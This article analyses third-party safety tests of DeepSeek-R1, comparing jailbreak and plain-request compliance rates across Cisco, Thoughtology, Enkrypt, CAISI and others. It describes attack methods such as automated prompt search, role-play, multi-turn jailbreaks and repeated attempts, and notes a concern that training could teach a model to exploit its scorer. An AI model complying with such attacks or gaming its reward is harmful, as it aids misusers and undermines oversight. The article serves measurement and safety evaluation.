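# Third-party safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 and whether it was a refusal-free substitute for guarded AI models

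## What DeepSeek-R1 was and why outsiders tested its refusals

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, which OpenAI had not done for o1. It released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter and sell the model. Within about two weeks, several outside testers reported that R1 answered harmful requests that they expected a leading model to refuse.

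### The model and its versions

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team first applied reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, directly to the base model. The model produced sixteen attempts at each question, and training made above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The scores came from simple rules, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.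 To make R1, the team returned to the base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and ran reinforcement learning again. They then trained it on a wider mix of reasoning and ordinary writing tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

In that last round, DeepSeek explicitly rewarded R1 for safe behaviour. The team had collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and used them to train a second model that scored R1's replies, including the reasoning. It added these rewards only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against a scoring model could teach R1 to exploit the scorer's flaws. R1 therefore went through safety training, and DeepSeek did not set out to release a model without refusals, but this does not establish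 how well the training worked.

R1 matched o1 more closely in mathematics and programming than in science and factual recall. Guo and colleagues report 79.8% for R1 on AIME 2024 against 79.2% for o1, and nearly equal ratings in competitive programming. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 75.7%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, since the team had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. A person who wants help with a dangerous chemistry or biology project presumably needs science and facts more than competition mathematics, so "on par with o1" somewhat overstates what R1 offered such a person. R1 was still a strong model, and on the science questions it beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading non-reasoning models in the comparison.

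The name R1 covers several models and services, so readers of the tests need to know which one was tested. Along with the full model, DeepSeek published six "distilled" models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which were existing Qwen and Llama models that the company had trained further on R1's output. On the same day it opened R1 to the public through its own website and through an API, the interface by which other companies' software calls a model. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025. Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek quietly updates R1 AI model amid anticipation for next-gen tech*, reported that the company described it as a "minor update", the first revision since January. Yet on the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, DeepSeek reported that the score on AIME 2025 had risen from 70% to 87.5% and the average length of reasoning per question from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens.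 In its note on the update, DeepSeek (2025) listed better benchmark scores, fewer fabricated statements and support for calling outside software functions, but did not mention refusals. Readers therefore cannot assume that a result for R1-0528 also applies to the less capable January model.

DeepSeek has since released several newer models, up to a preview of V4 in April 2026.

### Refusals and the ways past them

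To explain all the terms with one harmless example, suppose a public library sets up a chat model to talk with readers about detective novels and wants it never to reveal the murderer.

The library's developers first train the model to refuse by showing it many questions about culprits, each paired with a polite refusal, and rewarding it for declining. A refusal here means that a model declines to answer a request it was trained to treat as harmful. Compliance means that it answers, even incorrectly, so a model that names the gardener when the doctor did it has still complied.

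Refusal training makes a model tend to decline certain requests, but it can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. Suppose a library has a model trained not to reveal the endings of crime novels. The model might refuse to answer "Who is the murderer?" but comply when a reader asks for the signed confession letter that the murderer sends from prison. The second request is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. The library might pay a dozen crime-fiction enthusiasts to spend a week trying to get the model to reveal endings before it opens to the public.

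A hosted model is one that runs on the library's computers and that readers reach through a website. The library can log every question, ban a reader who tries for forty endings in one afternoon, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. It can also add a service filter, a separate check on what goes into the model or comes out of it, such as a small program that withdraws any reply containing the culprit's name. Guo and colleagues describe the filter in DeepSeek's own service, which uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious conversations. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each flagged conversation with written safety standards, and the system decides whether to retract the reply. In the company's own tests, the filter cut the share of unsafe replies from R1 by about two thirds.

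Suppose the library posts the model's file for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. A reader can then run it at home without logs, bans or the filter, which was never part of the file. The reader can also train the model further on examples that reveal the culprit, until the refusals fade. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in public models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, made the point more generally in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its report on a later Chinese open-weight model. CAISI said that users who run the weights themselves can get around a model's safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

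### The claim at issue

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their hosted models to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm. Those refusals would stop nobody if anyone could download a model of about the same strength that answered the same requests, because people turned away by a guarded model would switch to it. To some, R1 looked like such a refusal-free substitute, meaning a model that answers what guarded models refuse, about as usefully, and that would-be misusers can and would use. A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. It may answer readily but badly, or answer well but need machines that few misusers have. The argument ultimately depends on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means they have.

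### The main tests

Outsiders had several reasons to test R1 quickly. By late January, DeepSeek's app led the download charts in the United States and its low costs had unsettled the stock markets. Anyone with enough hardware could examine the weights without DeepSeek's permission. The company's own safety evidence came later. The safety comparison by Guo and colleagues uses leaderboard scores from April 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team added details on safety in response to peer reviewers of its *Nature* article.

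Some of the early criticism was not about whether R1 refused harmful requests. Meyer (2025), in the news article *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, gathered several complaints. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, found that the chatbot gave inaccurate answers or none to 83% of NewsGuard's news-related prompts, and the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public. KELA, a firm that tracks cybercrime, did address refusals when it announced on 27 January that it had jailbroken R1.

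Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania followed with an automated attack. On 5 February, Schneider (2025) released an interview in *ChinaTalk* with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that touched on DeepSeek and bioweapons. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes his verdict. In September, the US government published its results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table lists these alongside DeepSeek's in-house test.

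| Tester | Date | Version | Plain or attacked requests | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA, as reported by Meyer | 27 January 2025 | R1 | Attacked | No rate; jailbreaks worked "across a wide range of scenarios" |
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | About the end of January 2025 | R1 | Attacked, by an automated method | 100% of 50 requests |
| Anthropic, as quoted by TMTPost | Interview of 5 February 2025 | A DeepSeek model, version not specified | Not specified | No rate; "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" |
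| DeepSeek, in Guo and colleagues | 2025, published after R1's release | R1 | Direct questions | 25.2% of replies unsafe; 8.5% with the service filter |
| CAISI, in NIST | 30 September 2025 | R1-0528 | Attacked, with a common jailbreak | 94%, against 8% for US reference models |

The last column alone does not show how the testers phrased their requests, what they counted as an answer, or whether the answers would have helped anyone.

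The two most striking percentages, 100% and 94%, both describe requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They don't show that the model answers everyone who asks plainly. The rate for plain requests is more relevant to casual or impulsive users, while the jailbreak rate applies to someone willing to make a little effort. Refusals can also vary among plain requests. In its 2026 assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused on ten tasks that called for working attacks on known software flaws without stating such a purpose.

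The percentages from these tests are not directly comparable because the testers counted different things. Cisco's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one jailbreak attempt got an answer. CAISI's 94% is the share of requests that R1-0528 responded to under a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek sorted replies into unsafe, safe and rejected, and a reply that addressed the question but warned the user about its risks could count as safe. Testers also differ over which requests belong in a safety test. HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests from which Cisco drew its fifty, includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and Guo and colleagues attribute much of R1's poor score on it to intellectual property questions.

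Whether an answer helps is the hardest of these things to measure, and most refusal tests do not measure it. CAISI states that its 2026 set of sensitive biology questions "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". It also found that jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies, so a successful jailbreak can produce a less detailed answer than a direct question would. Even a correct, detailed answer may add little. The library's reader, for example, gains nothing from a jailbreak if an online plot summary already names the culprit.

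## Compliance under attack: the Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

The best-known figure about R1's refusals, an attack success rate of 100%, comes from a blog post that Cisco published on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. The testers took 50 requests from HarmBench, none of which contained a jailbreak. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request, and the testers counted the requests for which it found one. Fortune (2025) described the test slightly inaccurately when it reported that the researchers had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and that the model failed every time.

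### How the testers ran it

The team came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had acquired in 2024. They sampled 50 of HarmBench's 400 text requests at random and attacked six models: R1, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Cisco presents the search program as more capable than the team's earlier Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model writes and adapts prompts meant to get past another's safeguards. Cisco did not describe the new program in detail but promised a follow-up post.

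The testers set every model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word, to 0. At that setting a model always picks the likeliest word, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. This makes a test easier to repeat and prevents jailbreaks that rely on sending the same prompt repeatedly until chance produces an answer, but a model inclined to comply will still comply. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* wrongly took the setting to mean that the models were following their safety rules as strictly as possible.

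The team scored the replies with software that detects refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. Cisco put the total cost at under $50. If that covers all six models, the attack cost at most about 17 cents per request per model.

### What HarmBench contains

Earlier papers on automated attacks had each used their own requests and scoring rules, so nobody could compare their results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote *HarmBench* to provide a common test. It lists things that a public chatbot should not do, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Of its 400 text items, 200 are short, self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with a background passage, such as the profile of a voter whom the model is to persuade of a false story about ballot-stuffing.

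The items fall into seven subject categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons together with drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Their severity varies widely, but a request about chemical weapons counts as much as a request for song lyrics. The cybercrime category covers both malware and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the text items, so a random draw of 50 from the full list would contain about twelve. Cisco says its sample covered six categories.

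This unevenness does not affect R1's score, because R1 complied with all 50 requests, from the mildest to the worst. It does make the comparison with other models less reliable. GPT-4o, for instance, did not comply with seven requests. Its score would be the same whether those were the seven most dangerous in the sample, which would make it considerably safer than R1, or seven requests for song lyrics, which would make it hardly safer at all.

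In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if its code contains errors or the reply includes a warning. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its ability. For copyright requests, however, the protected text must actually appear in the reply. Cisco used HarmBench's requests but describes its own scoring, with an "affirmative answer" as the stated criterion. Under either rule, every reply could count as a success even if many of the answers were wrong.

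Some of the answers may also have been easy to find elsewhere. One member of the HarmBench team searched Google for answers to twenty requests from each of two older collections and found them for 50% of one sample and 55% of the other, but for none of twenty HarmBench requests with background passages. HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests are modeled on such collections, so a search engine would probably supply answers to a fair share of them.

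### The results

| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 | 15% to 40% |

The rates are those ITPro reported, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is corrected from 26% to 36%. ITPro prints 26% for both o1-preview and Claude, and the figure for Claude looks like a mistake. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives 26% for o1 and a range of 36% to 96% for the remaining models, which leaves 36% for Claude. ITPro's more detailed numbers also fit 36%. It reports that the attack worked on Claude for 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the rest. If eight of the 50 requests concerned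 cybercrime, that makes seven successes among those and eleven among the other 42, for a total of 18, or 36%.

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown at least partial resistance. The contrast with o1-preview is stark, but Llama resisted only two of the 50 requests, and three of the five comparison models complied with more than half. A commenter on the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1. Llama is also an open-weight model, which matters for the argument about substitution.

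### How much 50 requests can show

A different random draw of 50 requests would have produced somewhat different scores, and the intervals in the table allow for this. If the attack would succeed against R1 on 93% of all requests of this kind, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be 0.93 to the power of 50, or a little under 3%. If the true rate were much lower than 93%, a perfect score would be too unlikely by the usual statistical standard, so the interval starts at about 93%.

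Llama's interval, from 86% to 99.5%, overlaps most of R1's. A model with a true compliance rate of 96% would comply with all 50 requests in roughly one test out of eight. The test therefore does not distinguish R1 from Llama, and a headline that R1 alone "failed every test" depends on a difference of two requests.

Comparing the models request by request leads to the same conclusion. Cisco's description implies that every model faced the same 50 requests. If so, R1 and Llama behaved differently on only two, and Llama resisted the attack both times. If the two models were equally robust, both differences would favor the same model half the time. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, and GPT-4o resisted on all seven. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only once in 64 tests, so R1 was probably weaker than GPT-4o against this attack. Its gap from Gemini, Claude and o1-preview is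 far too large for chance to explain.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack succeeding equally often against safe and unsafe models cannot help a tester tell them apart, however high its success rate. An attack's usefulness for this depends on the gap between the two rates. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, one failure raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it takes six failures to shift the odds as far. Cisco's attack distinguished R1 from o1-preview very well but hardly distinguished it from Llama.

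### The attacker's budget and the judge

Cisco counts a request as a successful attack if even one attempt works, so the attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 10%, the success rate against the same model is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten, 88% with twenty, and 99.5% with fifty. Cisco did not publish the number of attempts it allowed for each request, so its percentages describe the models' resistance to an unknown number of attempts.

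Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that this effect had distorted published comparisons. In one study, researchers gave their new attack 392 tries at each request but scored an older attack on a single reply. They reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and concluded that the new attack was better. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

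They also put 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, without a jailbreak, and repeated each one 50 times at a high temperature. The model answered 83% of them at least once. Repetition alone came close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of seventeen jailbreak methods on the same model, though that study used a different system for judging replies.

The formula can overstate the gain from repeated attempts because requests differ in difficulty. If every request has a 10% chance of success per attempt, twenty attempts succeed on 88% of them. If instead a tenth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the average for a single attempt is still 10%, but twenty attempts also succeed on only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed something between these extremes. Raising the temperature left the average success rate of single attempts roughly unchanged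 over most of the range, but it gave more requests a small chance of success, so repeated attempts produced high scores. Cisco's program tried different prompts, and each gave it another chance to succeed. Repeating the same prompt would have gained it little at temperature 0.

A score of 100% therefore doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed. R1 may have complied on the first attempt every time, or only after dozens. A count of attempts per success would have shown how far R1 was from Llama, since two models that fail on 10% and 30% of attempts would both score close to 100% after fifty tries. The ranking may also depend on the kind of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco report, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over a conversation and found that the two ranked models differently. It concluded that single-prompt success rates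 may not be a sufficient basis for safety decisions.

The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success, is another source of error. Suppose that two models each give in to half the attacks, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rates can still be 60% and 46% if the judge tends to mark one model's safe replies as harmful and to miss harmful replies from the other. They mention a real case in which automated judges often classified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying as harmful.

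Looking mainly for refusals is a particularly crude way for software to classify replies. When Mazeika and colleagues compared several classification methods with human labels, a refusal-based method matched the labels about 70% of the time and their own classifier 93%. The human checks in Cisco's test should have removed the worst errors, but Cisco does not say how many replies people read or how often they changed the software's classification.

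### Whether cheap training was to blame

To explain R1's score, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, including reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through chains of thought, and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test could not show this because it had no control. To find out whether a training method weakens refusals, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without the method, give both versions the same safety training, and attack both. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, was built on the same base model as R1 and could have served as a rough control, but Cisco did not include it.

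The six models Cisco tested came from five companies and differed in size, training data, and the amount and kind of safety training. Some may also have had service filters. Mazeika and colleagues had this problem with earlier Claude and Gemini models, which outsiders could reach only through filters they couldn't switch off. Any of these differences could explain a gap in the scores.

Cisco's results do not fit its explanation very well. The most resistant of the six models, o1-preview, is a reasoning model like R1, while Llama and GPT-4o are not reasoning models and did nearly as badly as R1. Distillation is also an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek used it to make the smaller models and it could hardly have damaged the large one. ITPro wrote that no direct evidence linked DeepSeek's training techniques to the result.

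Something in the way DeepSeek trained R1 probably explains its poor showing. Mazeika and colleagues found that models from the same family resisted attacks about equally well whatever their size, whereas families differed greatly. They inferred that training data and procedures matter far more than size. But the cause may simply be too little safety training, as one commenter suggested under Cisco's post, rather than the cheap methods themselves. That would fit DeepSeek's late and brief use of safety rewards in R1's training. If so, a developer could address the problem by adding safety training while keeping the cheap methods.

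### Cisco's interest and what remains of the result

Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and its post about the test promotes that kind of product. It says the method resembles the one in its AI Defense product, and it ends its summary by stressing the importance of "third-party guardrails" for businesses. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the framing, including the choice of o1 to compare with R1 in the text and the speculation about cheap training, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the count. HarmBench and R1's weights are both public, so other researchers could attack R1 on the same requests and expose a badly wrong result. They could not repeat the test exactly without the search program, and at least one reader asked Cisco for the detailed procedure.

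Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming done for measurement from red-teaming done as an "existence proof", which demonstrates that a failure can happen. Cisco's test is a strong existence proof, though weak as a precise measurement. For each of 50 varied requests, an inexpensive program found a prompt that made R1 comply, without a person having to invent a trick for each one. An attacker with modest skills and such a program could presumably have done the same.

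The score for o1-preview shows that at least a hosted model could resist this attack in January 2025, so not every language model would have failed as R1 did. Cisco reported no figure for how R1 responds to someone who asks plainly, without using an attack.

### Other attacks on DeepSeek models in early 2025

Other security companies published three reports of attacks in the same week. In all three, DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak, but two did not cover R1 itself, so they add less to Cisco's result than three tests of R1 would.

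KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) appeared on 27 January, four days before Cisco's post. According to CyberInsider (2025), KELA found R1 particularly easy to jailbreak and got it to produce malware, disinformation and instructions for crimes. The finding concerns the full R1 but includes no success rate. SecurityWeek added that jailbreaks other developers had blocked long before still worked on DeepSeek's model. *Security Stress Test* reported a similar weakness in a much later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on which an old, publicly known attack worked unchanged.

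Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried three jailbreak methods on one of the larger distilled models, not on R1 itself. All three methods can unfold over several messages. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reported "significant bypass rates" but gave neither a percentage nor a number of attempts. It listed seven scenarios, from phishing emails to incendiary devices. Unit 42 said it had no reason to think that DeepSeek's web-hosted versions would respond differently, but it presented no test of them.

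Two details in the Unit 42 report are more informative than its general verdict. The model refused when a researcher plainly asked for a phishing email in the name of a large bank. Its first reply to one jailbreak was too general to use directly, and the researchers needed further prompts to get specific code. By the usual definition, the model had arguably complied at that first reply, so a success rate alone can leave out how usable the replies were. Unit 42 conceded that some of the information was readily available online and, like Cisco, used its report to promote company products.

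The security company Qualys did publish the number of attempts behind its failure rate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* reports that Qualys made 885 attempts with 18 types of jailbreak and that the model failed 58% of them. The tested model was a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters, little more than a hundredth of R1's size, although *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, a post by Qualys's chief technology officer, Bachwani (2025), introduces the work as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model".

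Qualys counted attempts, whereas Cisco counted requests for which any attempt succeeded, so Qualys's 58% does not show that the small model was safer than the one for which Cisco reported 100%. If an attacker could make five independent attempts at each request, each with a 58% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 99% of the requests.

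## Compliance with plain harmful requests

Cisco's 100% figure describes requests for which a program had found a working jailbreak. If R1 were "refusal-free", its plain-request rate, the share of harmful requests it answers when users ask directly without a jailbreak, would also be close to 100%. A high attack success rate cannot show this, because a jailbreak is only needed where the model would otherwise refuse.

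### Plain and attacked requests compared

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of how R1 reasons, measured how often R1 gave harmful replies to HarmBench requests. The researchers sent 200 requests directly, then tried the same requests with jailbreaks that R1 had written. They graded the replies with Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies to plain requests | Harmful replies under attack |
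|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |

R1 gave no harmful reply to 70% of the plain requests, so it was far from refusal-free on this set. It still did much worse than the two small models from Meta and Google, but jailbreaks removed almost all of that difference. Gemma gave a harmful reply to one in 200 plain requests, yet the jailbreaks worked on it about as often as on R1. All four models were weak against jailbreaks, so a test using only jailbreaks would have missed the gap on plain requests, which an ordinary user would notice.

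R1's rate of harmful replies also varied widely by subject. It replied harmfully to 59% of the misinformation requests, 46% of those about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and 43% of those about cybercrime, but to only 12% of those about other illegal activities and 5% of those about harassment. In the weapons and drugs category, R1 replied harmfully to 13 of 28 requests and V3 to 1 of 28, which accounts for half the overall gap between the two DeepSeek models.

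The later R1-0528 also scored 30.0% in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), on a different set of 120 requests, which language models drafted on the pattern of HarmBench and people checked and edited. Grok-3-mini scored 50.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 5.8%, while GPT-5 stayed between 3% and 6% at every reasoning setting. Because 120 requests are too few to distinguish R1-0528 from the two Gemini models, Google's hosted models answered plain harmful requests about as readily as DeepSeek's. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 2%, so a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse nearly all such requests.

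### The Hidden Risks study

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested R1 on a wider range of tasks. They compared it with V3, with OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, and with the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. They also included Llama 3.3, the Meta model from which DeepSeek had made the distilled one. GPT-4o graded the replies on four sets of harmful requests:

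- AirBench has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, which its makers took from government regulations and company policies.
- The MITRE set has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in a standard catalogue.
- The Code Interpreter set has 500 tasks that test whether a model will write or run malicious code.
- The phishing set has 200 conversations in which the model has instructions to deceive a victim, played by another language model.

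Zhou and colleagues report the share of safe replies. The table shows 100% minus that share, so higher numbers mean weaker refusals, as in the earlier tables.

| Model | AirBench | MITRE | Code Interpreter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4% | 92.6% | 50.4% | 100% |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 54.0% | 77.7% | 56.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 85.4% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1% | 72.9% | 29.6% | 96% |
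| o3-mini | 29.9% | 19.1% | 4.6% | 5% |

R1 was nearly refusal-free on cyberattacks and phishing. On the broad AirBench set, it gave unsafe replies about half the time, only slightly more often than Llama 3.3, and even o3-mini did so for three requests in ten. Of these tests, AirBench and MITRE come closest to measuring how often a model complies with plain harmful requests. The Code Interpreter tasks partly test whether a user can manipulate the model, and the phishing test assigns the model a role and runs over several turns.

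A model can score well on such tests by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To check for this, the researchers also used 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. R1 fully answered 96.0% of them and o3-mini 92.8%, so o3-mini's much stronger refusal of harmful requests came with only a small increase in needless refusals.

The distilled model did worse on all four sets than Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra training damaged the refusals Meta had built in. The result is fair evidence that distillation weakened refusals in the smaller models, but it cannot explain the full R1's results.

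The researchers graded R1's reasoning separately from its final answers. The reasoning was unsafe more often than the answers: 51.5% against 48.4% on AirBench, 95.2% against 92.6% on MITRE, and 61.1% against 50.4% on the Code Interpreter tasks. In some cases R1 worked through ways to carry out a request, identified it as illegal, and refused in the final answer. In milder cases it identified the problem early but mentioned loosely related information while generating a safe reply. Anyone who reads the reasoning sees this material, so counting only final answers somewhat understates how often R1 produces unsafe content.

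The researchers also examined how harmful the unsafe answers were. They took AirBench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which are programs that predict how highly people would rate a text. R1's unsafe answers scored as more helpful than V3's, and the distilled model's as more helpful than Llama 3.3's, apparently because they were more detailed and better organised. In the phishing test, an automated grader rated persuasive technique from 0 to 5, with average scores of 2.89 for R1, 2.17 for V3 and 1.61 for Llama 3.3.

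These scores suggest that two models with the same rate of unsafe answers can differ in how much they help someone misusing them. But the scores are weak evidence of real usefulness, because a reward model can give a high score to a reply that looks thorough, and the researchers did not test whether any instructions would have worked. Their conclusion that stronger reasoning makes unsafe answers more harmful is also based on only two pairs of models.

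### R1 against o3-mini

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) found far lower rates in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They sent 1,260 prompts to each model and confirmed 151 unsafe replies from DeepSeek's model (11.98%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.19%). They tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, not the full model, because their server could not run anything larger.

The comparison also tested the DeepSeek model without a service filter and o3-mini with one. OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the team counted all of these as safe. Without the filter, o3-mini would have matched the DeepSeek model's total only if it had answered 136 of the 565 unsafely, or about a quarter. That seems unlikely, since it gave 15 unsafe replies to the 695 prompts it received, especially if the filter caught the most obviously harmful ones.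 o3-mini itself was probably safer than the DeepSeek model, though by less than a factor of ten.

The prompts were not entirely plain. The team's software, ASTRAL, combined fourteen harmful subjects with six writing styles, including slang, misspellings and role-play, and five kinds of persuasion, such as citing an authority. Its makers wanted to imitate the variety of real users rather than defeat safeguards, but role-play and appeals to authority are also common in jailbreaks. Technical language and role-play drew the most unsafe replies from the distilled model, while only 8% came from slang and uncommon dialects together. The kind of persuasion made little difference.

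GPT-3.5 graded the replies first, and the researchers then read every reply it had marked as unsafe or uncertain. They did not read the 1,096 DeepSeek replies that GPT-3.5 had marked as safe. Any harmful replies among those would raise the 12% rate of harmful replies.

### "Eleven times more likely"

The *Red Teaming Report* (2025) from the security company Enkrypt AI lists R1 as "11x more likely to create harmful output" than o1, a ratio that made headlines. It is based on R1 producing harmful output in 45% of what the company calls its harmful tests, which implies a rate of about 4% for o1.

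Enkrypt either hid the goal of each request inside a story or used a standard prompt that a program kept adjusting in response to the model's replies. Because these requests were not plain, the 45% is an attack success rate and should be compared with Cisco's 100% rather than the 30% from *Thoughtology*.

Even for attacks, the ratio is of little use without the base rate, the level from which the comparison starts. If one model answers 1 of 100 harmful requests and another answers 11, the second is eleven times as likely to answer but still refuses 89. If the two models answer 9 and 99, the second is again eleven times as likely to answer, but it refuses only one. Someone looking for a model without refusals would find the model that answers 11 nearly useless and the one that answers 99 almost perfect.

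Enkrypt's own results show how ratios can mislead. The table works out the comparison models' rates from the ratios in the report.

| Test | R1's rate | Compared with | Stated ratio | Implied rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | o1 | 11 | 4% | 41 points |
| Harmful content | 45% | GPT-4o | 2.5 | 18% | 27 points |
| Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity | 13% | o1 | 3.5 | 4% | 9 points |
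| Insecure code | 78% | GPT-4o | 1.25 | 62% | 16 points |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | GPT-4o | 4.5 | 1.5% | 5 points |

R1 seldom produced toxic language, and GPT-4o produced insecure code most of the time. The ratios alone (4.5 times for toxic language and 1.25 times for insecure code) don't show this. The ratio for toxic language is more than three times the ratio for insecure code, but the difference in percentage points is only a third as large.

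Ratios are also unstable when the base rate is small. If Enkrypt had used 100 prompts and o1 had answered four of them, two more answers from o1 would have cut the ratio from about 11 to 7.5 with no change in R1's behaviour.

The claim became broader as it spread. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* applied a comparison with one model to chatbots in general, although Enkrypt's ratio against GPT-4o was 2.5. It also treated a count of harmful outputs as a measure of danger. Enkrypt described its own results loosely too. Its article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), said that R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations. The text printed in Enkrypt's report is an essay about how such groups recruit, with "Understanding and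 Countering the Tactics" in its title. A stricter grader might not have counted it as harmful.

### What moves the rate

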